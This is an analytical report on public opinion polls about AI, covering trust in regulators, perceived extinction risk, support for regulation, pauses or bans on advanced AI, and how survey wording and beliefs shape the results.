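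Answers about trust also reflect feelings that have little to do with AI. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the US, 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the country to do this, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The clearest case is India, where 89 percent of adults trusted their country to regulate AI, although 35 percent said they had heard nothing at all about it. At least 24 percent of Indian adults must therefore have given both answers.

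Where criticising the government is dangerous, people may also say they trust it because that is the safe answer. This could inflate results from China and, to a lesser degree, Singapore, which had the highest trust in the Ipsos survey at 81 percent. Hungary's results are only weak evidence of political pressure. Hungarians expressed much more trust to a Pew interviewer than they did to Ipsos online, but the gap is almost the same in Canada, where few people fear their government.

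Pew also asked about foreign regulators. A median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the US and 27 percent trusted China. These answers, too, followed people's general opinion of each power.

### Extinction and sentience

Comparable figures on extinction exist for only a few rich Western countries. In its September 2026 poll, Politico asked people in the US, the UK, Canada, France, Germany and Spain about the risk of AI destroying humanity. In the US, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. The share ranged from 55 to 65 percent across the six countries, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. Between 22 and 33 percent saw a very low risk or none.

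Americans are towards the worried end of both ranges, and they stand out more when we look only at the strongest answer. In the US, 17 percent thought the destruction of humanity almost certain. The average across the six countries was 12 percent, so the average for the other five was about 11 percent.

The six countries differ less on the risk that AI will destroy humanity than on AI in daily life. Their results on that risk are within 10 points of each other, but in Pew's 2025 survey the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life ranged from 29 percent in Germany to 50 percent in the US. Many Germans who are fairly relaxed about everyday AI must therefore see at least a moderate risk that it will destroy humanity.

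There is no comparable figure for China, India or any country in Africa or Latin America. The closest evidence is an international poll that Public First conducted in the first half of 2026. GZERO Media (2026) reports that many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. These answers can't be compared with ratings of a stated risk, because respondents raised the fear in their own words. Losing control of AI also need not mean extinction.

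There is no comparable international data on sentience. The Sentience Institute's trend data covers only the US, and the regional differences that the Collective Intelligence Project reports may be based on a few dozen people per region.

### Explanations for the differences

A pattern among countries doesn't have to hold among the people in them, as Pew's figures on awareness show. Within a single country, excitement about AI often goes with having heard a lot about it. In South Korea, 39 percent of adults who have heard a lot are mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who have heard a little. Yet countries where more people have heard a lot about AI are, if anything, slightly more concerned, with a correlation of 0.36 across the 25 countries. Explanations based only on country averages therefore need support from comparisons between individuals.

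Pew found a correlation of 0.81 between awareness of AI and national income per person. Concern about AI is much more weakly related to income. The median share of people who were more concerned than excited was 36 percent in the 16 high-income countries and 31 percent in the nine middle-income ones. Leaving out people who gave no answer reduces the gap to about 4 points. Some of the least concerned countries, including South Korea, Israel and Japan, are rich.

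Income may matter more for fears about jobs. In Pew's 2026 survey, people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). The US was the third most pessimistic of the 37 countries (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). Rich countries have more of the office work that current AI does well, so their people may have more to lose. That would also fit Lippert's finding that general concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries in 2026, a clearer divide than in the 2025 data.

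Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where most people think it will benefit the economy. The comparison uses averages from 30 countries and is close to circular, because expecting AI to help the economy is one way of being optimistic about AI. A stronger test would compare excitement with actual economic growth, or with how people feel about their prospects in general.

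Within countries, people who use the internet almost constantly are less worried about AI. In Greece, 20 percent of them were more concerned than excited, compared with 52 percent of people who are online less often. Age probably accounts for part of that difference, since young Greeks are far less concerned than older ones.

The link between a country's AI use and its worry about AI depends on how researchers measure use. The Melbourne study finds that people in emerging economies use AI at work the most and also trust it more. But Stanford HAI notes that in data covering whole populations, AI use rises with national income. If that is right, some of the most worried countries also use AI the most, so low use can't explain their worry.

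In most of the countries Pew surveyed, people over 50 were more concerned about AI than people under 35. But population age doesn't explain the differences between countries, because people of the same age answered differently from one country to another. Among adults under 35, the share who were more concerned than excited was 14 percent in Japan, 18 percent in Greece, 42 percent in Australia and 47 percent in the US. Americans under 35 were about as concerned as Britons over 50. Japan was also among the less concerned countries, despite having one of the world's oldest populations.

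**Trust in institutions.** Comparisons between individuals and between countries both give this explanation some support. In 19 countries, people mainly excited about AI were more likely than those mainly concerned to trust their country to regulate it. Across all 25 countries, concern is lower where trust is higher, with a correlation of about −0.5, or −0.4 without India.

The result depends on how trust is measured, though. In the 21 countries that Ipsos also surveyed, the correlation is −0.5 with Pew's measure of trust but only −0.2 with Ipsos'. Cause and effect are also unclear, as confidence in regulators could make people less worried about AI, or people who are content with their country could be more positive about both. Attitudes to AI also explain little of the variation in trust. For example, Greeks who are excited about AI are less likely to trust their country to regulate it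 (51 percent) than Germans who are mainly concerned (56 percent).

Heavier or gloomier media coverage could well explain part of the American result, but the surveys don't test this. Chalfant contrasts opinion worldwide with Washington, where talk of AI doom and the backlash against data centers is constant. Pew asked people how much they had heard or read about AI, but not whether it was favourable. Within countries, those who had heard the most were more excited about AI, so if coverage does frighten Americans, its tone probably matters more than its amount.

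## What people want done about AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to do more to regulate it. Their support for halting development of the most advanced AI is much less clear, ranging from 21 to 64 percent in polls from September 2025 to September 2026. The AI Policy Institute got answers 42 points apart within a single survey by changing which alternative to a halt it offered.

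### Questions with no cost attached

Survey questions are easiest to say yes to when they don't mention anything people would have to give up. Labow reports, for example, that when AP-NORC asked US adults about the pace of AI development in September 2026, 64 percent called it too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so they could rate all of them highly. At least about 30 percent must have rated both human control and innovation highly, and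 their answers don't show which they would choose if the two conflicted.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026 whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its report *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) says that 65 percent answered too little, 26 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. Majorities of both Democrats (77 percent) and Republicans (53 percent) answered "too little". The center has published two figures for independents from the same survey, 72 percent in that report and 61 percent in its later *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), perhaps because it classified people differently. The sample included only about 160 independents, so neither figure is precise.

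The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked a similar question in March, at about the same time, but allowed only yes or no. It found that 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 13 percent thought it was. Among people with an opinion, 85 percent wanted more, compared with 66 percent in Annenberg's survey. The samples differ, but Annenberg's "about the right amount" option probably explains much of the gap, because people with mild views could choose it.

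Earlier questions in a survey can also raise support for a policy by giving respondents a reason to want it. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 76 percent would require AI companies to prove their systems safe before release. Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and its questionnaire lists that item right after one on whether AI could help develop biological or nuclear weapons, or blackmail users.

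### When the price is slower development

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 91 percent of adults said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Quinnipiac came closer to posing a trade-off when it asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which 86 percent favoured and 9 percent opposed.

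Mentioning slower development seems to have made little difference. But most adults in AP-NORC's poll that month thought AI was developing too fast, and people who think so want both the safety standards and the slowdown. The 86 percent figure is good evidence that few Americans oppose standards to keep AI development from slowing, but it doesn't show how many would support them if it meant losing something they care about.

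Other pollsters have used similar pairings. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 percent preferred rapid advances. The first option includes a good outcome and the second comes with a risk of mistakes, so the 77 percent partly reflects a preference for good outcomes.

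Fox News mentioned a more serious drawback of slow development, falling behind other countries. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This is stronger evidence than the Axios Harris result, though voters could still believe that the United States would stay ahead if it were careful. Many seem to want both to be careful and to stay ahead. Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with US technological competition, found that Americans favour advancing AI and also want to keep rules on safety and data security.

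A survey question that said stricter AI rules might delay new medical treatments would be a harder test of support for those rules, because it would set safety against something most people hope to get from AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, a far larger share than for any of the other six areas the survey covered.

### The AI Policy Institute's forced choices

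The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, gave likely voters several pairs of policies in June 2026. The "guardrails" option would require companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models. The "ban" would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The "no regulation" option would place no requirements on AI models and make users bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

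Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, guardrails to a ban by 66 to 21, and a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. If the same voters answered all three questions, at least 42 percent preferred a ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to guardrails. The AI Policy Institute interprets support for the ban mainly as a rejection of unregulated AI, which seems right.

The institute also says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording doesn't support this. The guardrails option mentions preventing bioweapons and stopping AI from evading human control, but no cost, such as higher prices or slower innovation. The no-regulation option mentions no benefit and is an extreme version of the case against new rules. Voters who think existing law already holds AI companies responsible for enough had no option that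 matched their view.

Supporters of a ban could also object to the wording. The guardrails option describes measures that would prevent AI from evading human control, which implies that companies know how to build them. Many people want a halt because they doubt that companies can. A voter who accepts the description has little reason to prefer a ban, since guardrails would remove the same danger and let development continue.

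Other questions in the survey did include arguments from both sides. The table compares some of them with questions that didn't, using the full wording and results from the AI Policy Institute.

| Proposal | For | Against | Arguments from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | 86% | 6% | No |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 84% | 7% | No |
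| Guardrails instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% | No |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Yes |
| Required government review instead of voluntary review | 65% | 22% | No |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | Yes |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Yes |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% | Yes |

Support is generally lower where voters read an opposing argument, but the alternative offered and the question format can matter too. Without any arguments, just 65 percent of voters supported required review, probably because the alternative was voluntary review, which is more acceptable to voters than no regulation. The highest figures come from statements that voters could only agree or disagree with, a format that encourages agreement. The statement about Congress also presents "a serious risk"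 of losing control as fact before the proposal that Congress deal with it.

The arguments on each side are familiar but general. Opponents of a formal review warn of red tape, slower innovation and too much government control, while supporters of the safety-testing bill talk about preventing large-scale harm. The most concrete opposing argument, that adversaries like China could continue developing AI without restrictions, appeared in the question on international standards. That proposal had the lowest support of the eight. Its support among Republicans was 49 percent to 33, which a general dislike of international agreements could explain as well as the argument about China does.

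Even so, every proposal in the table had at least twice as many supporters as opponents. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81 percent to 6, an even larger lead than nationally. Repeating the question among different voters makes it less likely that the national result was a fluke, but it doesn't correct for one-sided wording.

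### The Future of Life Institute's survey on superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025 through the firm Bryson Gillette. It defined superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at almost all mental tasks, then asked how it should be developed. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent opposed developing it at least until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this down into 30 percent who said never and 34 percent who would allow it once someone confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

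If scientists agreed that superhuman AI was safe, 34 percent of respondents would let companies build it, and 30 percent would still oppose it. The combined 64 percent is a fair count of people who object to building it now, but fewer than half of them want a permanent ban.

The Future of Life Institute made some effort to present both sides in its survey. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the text shown to respondents, which says that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents also rated six benefits and six risks of superhuman AI, so those who went on to oppose development had seen its possible benefits. Sixty-seven percent thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent thought that possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

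The description is less balanced on speed. It says many AI researchers believe AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks, but it doesn't mention researchers who expect a slower transition. The conditional answer is also hard to reject because it offers the benefits later without specifying how long confirmation might take or whether it is possible.

The Future of Life Institute released the survey alongside a public call to prohibit superhuman AI, and its publicity overstated the results. It described the 5 percent who wanted development "as quickly as possible" as the only supporters of the status quo. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But 16 percent wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly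 as possible or through normal business processes, and the latter is arguably how companies develop it today. Another 16 percent had ambiguous views. Tegmark's 95 percent also includes people who weren't sure.

Respondents could support several approaches at once, so the results show which approaches they would accept, not which they want most. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 percent supported both. That makes sense if they would be content with either. The answers of people who work in AI or machine learning are harder to explain. Fifty-two percent of them supported unrestricted development, yet their most popular option was heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

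### Pause, stop or slow down

Four of the surveys asked people about halting advanced AI, three of them until it is safer and Politico's to reduce its risks. The table orders the results by how many people chose a halt. The results for Politico's poll are from the Express Tribune.

| Survey | Choice that people faced | Chose the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | 64% |
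| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Pause development, or continue it | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or guardrails | 21% |

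Politico's wording was the most even-handed because each option came with one reason. Respondents could say that AI is already "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Forty-eight percent chose the pause, 31 percent chose to continue, and 21 percent chose neither.

A Quinnipiac poll gave respondents four options for what US AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down. The remaining 23 percent chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

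Quinnipiac's middle option, slowing down, can explain the gap between Politico's 48 percent and Quinnipiac's 30. If Quinnipiac's respondents had been given Politico's choice instead, and everyone who wanted to stop had chosen the pause, reaching 48 percent would take another 18 points. These would most likely come from the 47 percent who wanted to slow down, and fewer than two in five of them would need to prefer a pause to continuing. That is quite plausible for people who think AI is moving too fast, so both results could be consistent with the same public opinion.

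A middle option also attracts people who haven't thought much about the question and don't want to commit. "Slow down" is especially easy to choose because it doesn't specify how much slower or for how long. It fits people who want companies to spend an extra month on testing as well as people who want a ten-year delay. The 47 percent may therefore include some who want something close to a stop and others who want little more than what companies already do.

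CBS News also found in its September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's figures support this for the largest group, but three in ten adults want companies to stop.

Support for slowing AI development may depend on how many of a poll's answer options favor a slowdown. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 percent chose to stop or slow down, while 64 percent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Half of Quinnipiac's options called for a slower pace, compared with one of AP-NORC's three. People often treat the options as a guide to which opinions are reasonable, so Quinnipiac's list could have moved undecided people towards a slowdown. The questions also differed, since AP-NORC asked people to judge the pace of development and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do.

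Support for a halt depends on the alternatives offered, so none of these percentages is the true level. Politico's result is the most relevant to a straight vote between pausing and continuing. Quinnipiac's is more relevant to a legislature that could also choose a slower pace. The AI Policy Institute's 21 percent suggests that a halt would lose badly to safety rules that people believed would work.

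### Broad support and cheap support

These polls could mean that Americans of both parties firmly want AI under control, or that they say yes to safety because they can do so without giving anything up. The party figures give some support to both readings.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
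| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Ban instead of no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| Pause development (The Express Tribune; Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Guardrails instead of no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Safety tests before release (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 72% | 0 |

Democrats and Republicans largely agree on safety rules in the abstract. They differ more over how to judge what is happening now and whether to halt development. The AI Policy Institute's survey found a 17-point gap between the parties on the ban and a 15-point gap on whether to ban local data centers or allow them with guardrails, although the institute calls party differences negligible and reports the widest as 11 points, on export controls. Among Republicans, 61 percent supported government-led safety standards and 49 percent supported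 international standards, although the institute says every oversight measure it tested had the support of at least 65 percent of Republicans.

Some of the gap between the parties on current policy may reflect opinions of Donald Trump. He has opposed slowing AI development, so a Democrat who says the government has done too little may be criticising him as much as asking for a particular rule. In Annenberg's spring survey, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better. That 65-point gap is large, though the center stresses that it was the smallest among the issues it tested. Agreement between the parties could weaken quickly if one of them made AI regulation its cause.

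Few people oppose regulation, even when a question gives them reasons to, and this is the best evidence that support is real. Only 8 percent told Annenberg that the government had done too much, and opposition in the AI Policy Institute's table never exceeds 26 percent. Even among people in Annenberg's spring survey who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43 percent said that the government had done too little to regulate it, although that group had only about a hundred people.

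Urgency ratings are less convincing evidence, because voters can call any number of issues urgent. In a 2026 Fox News poll, nearly 8 in 10 voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But when voters have to choose their top priorities, few include AI.

Distrust of AI companies gives people in both parties a reason to want rules. In Quinnipiac's September poll, about three-quarters of adults had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Gallup (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. When the AI Policy Institute asked who should lead on safety standards, 62 percent chose the government and 24 percent chose the companies.

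Many people distrust the government on AI, even if they prefer it to AI companies. Fox News found that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly. In AP-NORC's poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 percent trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans to handle it. Another 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party.

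People are also divided or unsure about who should regulate AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 percent wanted the states to, while a third weren't sure. When the Future of Life Institute offered a wider range of bodies, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, followed closely by national regulators.

This uncertainty may help explain why Quinnipiac's question about "independent safety standards" drew 86 percent support. People who distrust both companies and politicians can support independent standards without deciding who would write them. Support was 59 percent for the AI Policy Institute's question on testing for national security risks, which named the government as the tester and quoted critics who feared that it would gain too much influence over private companies. The questions differ in other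 ways, and one poll covered likely voters while the other covered all adults, so the 27-point gap doesn't show how much the word "government" reduces support.

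## Do beliefs about AI predict support for regulation or a slowdown?

People who see AI as dangerous are much more likely to want it slowed down or banned. Beliefs about what AI can do are linked less strongly and less consistently to policy views, and very few studies check whether those beliefs are correct. Surveys can show which views occur together, but not why people want restrictions. People may want them because of how capable or dangerous they think AI is, or for another reason, such as a dislike of large companies.

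### Where a wrong belief could lead

Overestimating AI could make someone want more restrictions or fewer, and so could underestimating it.

| | Reason to want more restrictions | Reason to want fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates AI | Something that powerful could do enormous harm | A delay would hold back cures and economic growth |
| Underestimates AI | Something that unreliable shouldn't make decisions about people | A passing fad doesn't need new laws |

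Fear and delight are both sensible reactions to believing that AI is very capable. If half of the people who overestimate AI were frightened by it and the other half were delighted, the two reactions would cancel out. A survey would then find no correlation between capability beliefs and policy views, even though the beliefs affected everyone who held them.

The link may also depend on the policy. Someone who thinks AI is unreliable has good reason to want it tested before hospitals use it. They have little reason to support a ban on AI that is smarter than humans, because they don't expect anyone to build it.

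### Rethink Priorities' first survey in April 2023

Two months before its poll on the extinction statement, Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a pause on some AI research, after technology leaders had called for one in an open letter. Elsey and Moss (2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*) estimate from 2,444 respondents that 51 percent of US adults supported the pause and 25 percent opposed it. Seventy percent thought a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 21 percent disagreed. YouGov had recently found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause. Elsey and Moss suggest their figure is lower because their wording was more neutral.

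An estimated 4 percent named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 percent named nuclear war. Respondents could pick just one cause, so the question didn't count people who thought AI was a close second. On a separate question, 22 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. At least 29 percent of adults, more than half of the pause's supporters, must therefore have supported it without thinking extinction was that likely. Some of them may still have wanted a pause because of a small chance of extinction.

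Some optimists also supported regulation. Forty-eight percent of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, so at least 18 percent of all adults held that view and still wanted an agency to regulate AI.

Rethink Priorities used regression to estimate which beliefs went with support for a pause, holding age, race, sex, region, education, income and party constant. Support for a pause was higher among people who expected more harm from AI, worried about it more or thought extinction within 50 years more likely. Only the expected balance of good and harm was clearly linked to support for regulation. Worry and belief in extinction tended in the same direction, but those associations weren't robust.

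Differences between demographic groups in support for a pause don't match their beliefs about AI's capability. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would become more intelligent than people, yet more of them supported a pause. Older adults were also more sceptical of this and less inclined to think extinction at all likely, but the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause. Within each group, people who believed AI would be most capable could still have been the most supportive of a pause. But something other than beliefs about AI's intelligence must explain why women and older people were more supportive, possibly general caution about new technology.

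An earlier poll is also evidence against pessimism being the main reason people want regulation. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans nearly the same question about a federal agency and found 55 percent in favour, 15 points fewer than Rethink Priorities found in April. Yet more of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good (41 percent, compared with 31 percent). The comparison is rough, because the samples differed and Monmouth described AI as computers that "can think for themselves".

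### Perceived danger and trust

The most detailed US analysis, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), uses the Sentience Institute's mid-2023 survey on AI safety. It combines 1,098 people's answers into scales from 1 to 7. The risk scale measures perceived risk of human extinction and of harm to oneself, to people in the US and to future generations. The slowdown scale measures support for public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The ban scale measures support for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centers that could train it, and sentient AI.

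The table gives each belief's simple correlation with each policy scale, next to its standardised coefficient from a regression. The regression includes all four beliefs and controls for age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI.

| | Slowdown: correlation | Slowdown: with controls | Ban: correlation | Ban: with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
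| Trust in AI systems | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

A standardised coefficient of 0.49 means a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk goes with a rise of 0.49 standard deviations in support for a slowdown. On the original scales, people who rate the risk about 1.6 points higher support a slowdown about 0.8 points more and a ban about 1 point more. These are large associations for survey research. Demographics, politics and exposure alone explained 8 percent of the variation in support for a slowdown. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28 percent, and adding perceived risk as well brought it to 46 percent.

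The form of the questions probably explains some of the strength of this correlation. All four risk questions and all three ban questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and agreeing always meant more fear or more support for a ban. People who tend to agree with any statement would therefore score high on both scales. This tendency can't explain the whole correlation, because people who agreed that they trust chatbots tended to support a ban less. The slowdown scale also correlates nearly as strongly with perceived risk, even though it includes a statement opposing regulation, which offsets some of the bias.

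Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government more are more supportive of restrictions, but this holds only among people with equal trust in AI and AI companies. Without those controls, there is almost no relationship. On the one direct question about trust in governments, people with more trust were *less* supportive of a slowdown, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust AI companies, which is associated with less support for a slowdown. The simple correlation is more useful to a politician predicting which voters support a slowdown, because it doesn't hold their trust in companies constant.

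Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a weaker link between perceived risk and support for regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people from opt-in panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents rated AI from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" and said how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. People on the risk side agreed 0.63 points more on a seven-point scale than people on the opportunity side, after controls for country, age, gender, education, income, occupation, ideology, AI knowledge, and trust in government and technology firms. That is a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between groups at opposite ends of the risk scale. In the US survey, a difference of only one standard deviation in perceived risk went with about half a standard deviation more support for a slowdown.

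That difference is probably due in part to the policies themselves. People who welcome a technology can still want rules for it, but few want to slow it down. Rethink Priorities' survey fits this explanation, since fear of extinction was clearly associated with support for a pause but not with support for regulation.

People at the midpoint of Lundgren and Tallberg's risk scale were the least supportive of regulation, 0.21 points below those who saw AI mainly as an opportunity. Many of them may have had no opinion and chosen the middle answer to both questions. About 39 percent of the whole sample failed a demanding attention check, so some probably weren't reading closely.

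### Experience with AI

People who encounter AI more often are less keen to restrict it, but this may be because they trust it more. In Bullock and colleagues' analysis, exposure to AI went with less support for a slowdown (a coefficient of −0.16) when the only controls were demographics and politics. The link disappeared when they added trust. (Their main table gives exposure a coefficient of 0.16 in the full model, but this duplicates the figures for government trust and is probably a copying error. Their robustness check gives −0.03.)

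Two other US surveys from May 2024 found similar associations. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found that members of the public who used generative AI more were less supportive of banning AI with subjective experience. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), which surveyed 1,330 adults, found that concern about AI was related to experience with tools such as ChatGPT, trust in science, and whether people generally favour caution or unrestricted innovation. As with worry about jobs, these results don't show whether using AI changes people's views or whether people who already like AI use it more.

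### Beliefs about what AI can do

People can fear AI because it is powerful or because it makes mistakes, so perceived risk doesn't measure perceived capability. A German survey from June 2023 comes closer to separating the two. The polling firm Forsa interviewed a probability sample of 1,506 people by telephone for the federal government. It asked them whether AI will produce content indistinguishable from human work, whether they fear that AI will become uncontrollable, and whether there should be legal requirements for AI.

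Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a model of which answers depend on which others. The belief about human-like content explained 0.0 percent of the variance in support for legal requirements. But 90 percent of respondents supported such requirements, so there was little variance to explain.

Fear of losing control varied more, and its relationship with the capability belief was not a straight line. The table shows the model's estimates.

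| AI will produce content indistinguishable from human work | Strongly agree that they fear AI will become uncontrollable | Agree strongly or somewhat |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 44% | 64% |
| Somewhat disagree | 26% | 53% |
| Somewhat agree | 26% | 65% |
| Strongly agree | 50% | 76% |

People who were sure that AI would match human work were the most afraid, but those who were sure it wouldn't were more afraid than those who mildly doubted it. This could be because some people fear AI because they think it is capable and others because they think it isn't. A simpler explanation is that some people choose the strongest answer to every question. The right-hand column reduces that problem by combining strong and mild agreement, and the dip in the middle is much shallower there. A single correlation between capability beliefs and fear would not show this pattern.

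Fear of AI was more clearly related to whether people expected it to be useful. Among those who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 64 percent strongly feared losing control of it, compared with 23 percent of those who strongly agreed.

People with a greater fear of losing control were also more likely to want stricter rules. Forty-eight percent of the most fearful respondents thought the EU's planned AI regulation was not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of the least fearful. Cremaschi and colleagues calculate that this fear explains 87.7 percent of the variance in views of the regulation. That figure can't refer to variation in people's actual answers. The probabilities in the paper imply that fear accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in whether people thought the rules were not strict enough.

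Seventy-seven percent of respondents hadn't heard of the EU regulation, but only 8 percent said they didn't know whether it was appropriate, so about 70 percent judged rules they had never heard of. Their answers may have reflected their general feelings about AI, in which case the questions about the rules and about control partly measured the same thing.

### Do people who expect extinction put AI first?

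If belief in extinction strongly affected people's politics, those who hold it should be far more likely than others to treat AI as a priority. The Argument's 2026 poll allows a rough check. In it, 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, and 6 percent named AI as a top-two issue. Jain also reports that exactly 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI. By subtraction, about 2 percent thought extinction likely and named AI, while about 4 percent named AI but did not think extinction likely.

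| Share of all voters | AI in their top two issues | AI not in their top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue (2 out of 27), compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding alone could produce that gap. Even if the figure of 27 is exact, the true shares in the sample could be 6 percent of believers and 7 percent of others, or 9 percent and 4 percent. Sampling error adds a margin of at least 2 points to the difference. The published numbers are therefore too imprecise to show whether believers are more likely to make AI a priority, but more than nine in ten believers put other issues first.

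The comparison also measures voters' priorities, not their support for any policy. A voter who names AI as a top issue may want Congress to regulate it, protect jobs or help US companies beat China, and one who doesn't name it may still support a slowdown when asked. The full results are behind a paywall and may directly compare belief in extinction with policy views.

Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Another result from the poll fits this idea, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. People may be more willing to restrict AI where they can see its effects, but they may also feel more sympathy for factory workers, whose jobs have been a political issue for decades.

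### How distrust could produce a correlation

The strong link between perceived risk and support for a slowdown doesn't prove that fear of AI causes the support. Both could come from a general distrust of powerful institutions. This table illustrates that possibility with invented figures for 1,000 people. Half of them distrust institutions, which makes them more likely both to think AI is dangerous and to support a slowdown. Thinking AI is dangerous has no effect on anyone's policy views in this example.

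| Invented example | Support among those who think AI dangerous | Support among those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust institutions | 320 of 400 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Trust institutions | 40 of 100 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Everyone | 360 of 500 (72%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |

Within each row, people who think AI is dangerous are no more supportive of a slowdown than anyone else. Across the whole population, they are 24 points more supportive because most of them are distrustful. Persuading them that AI is safe would not change their views on a slowdown.

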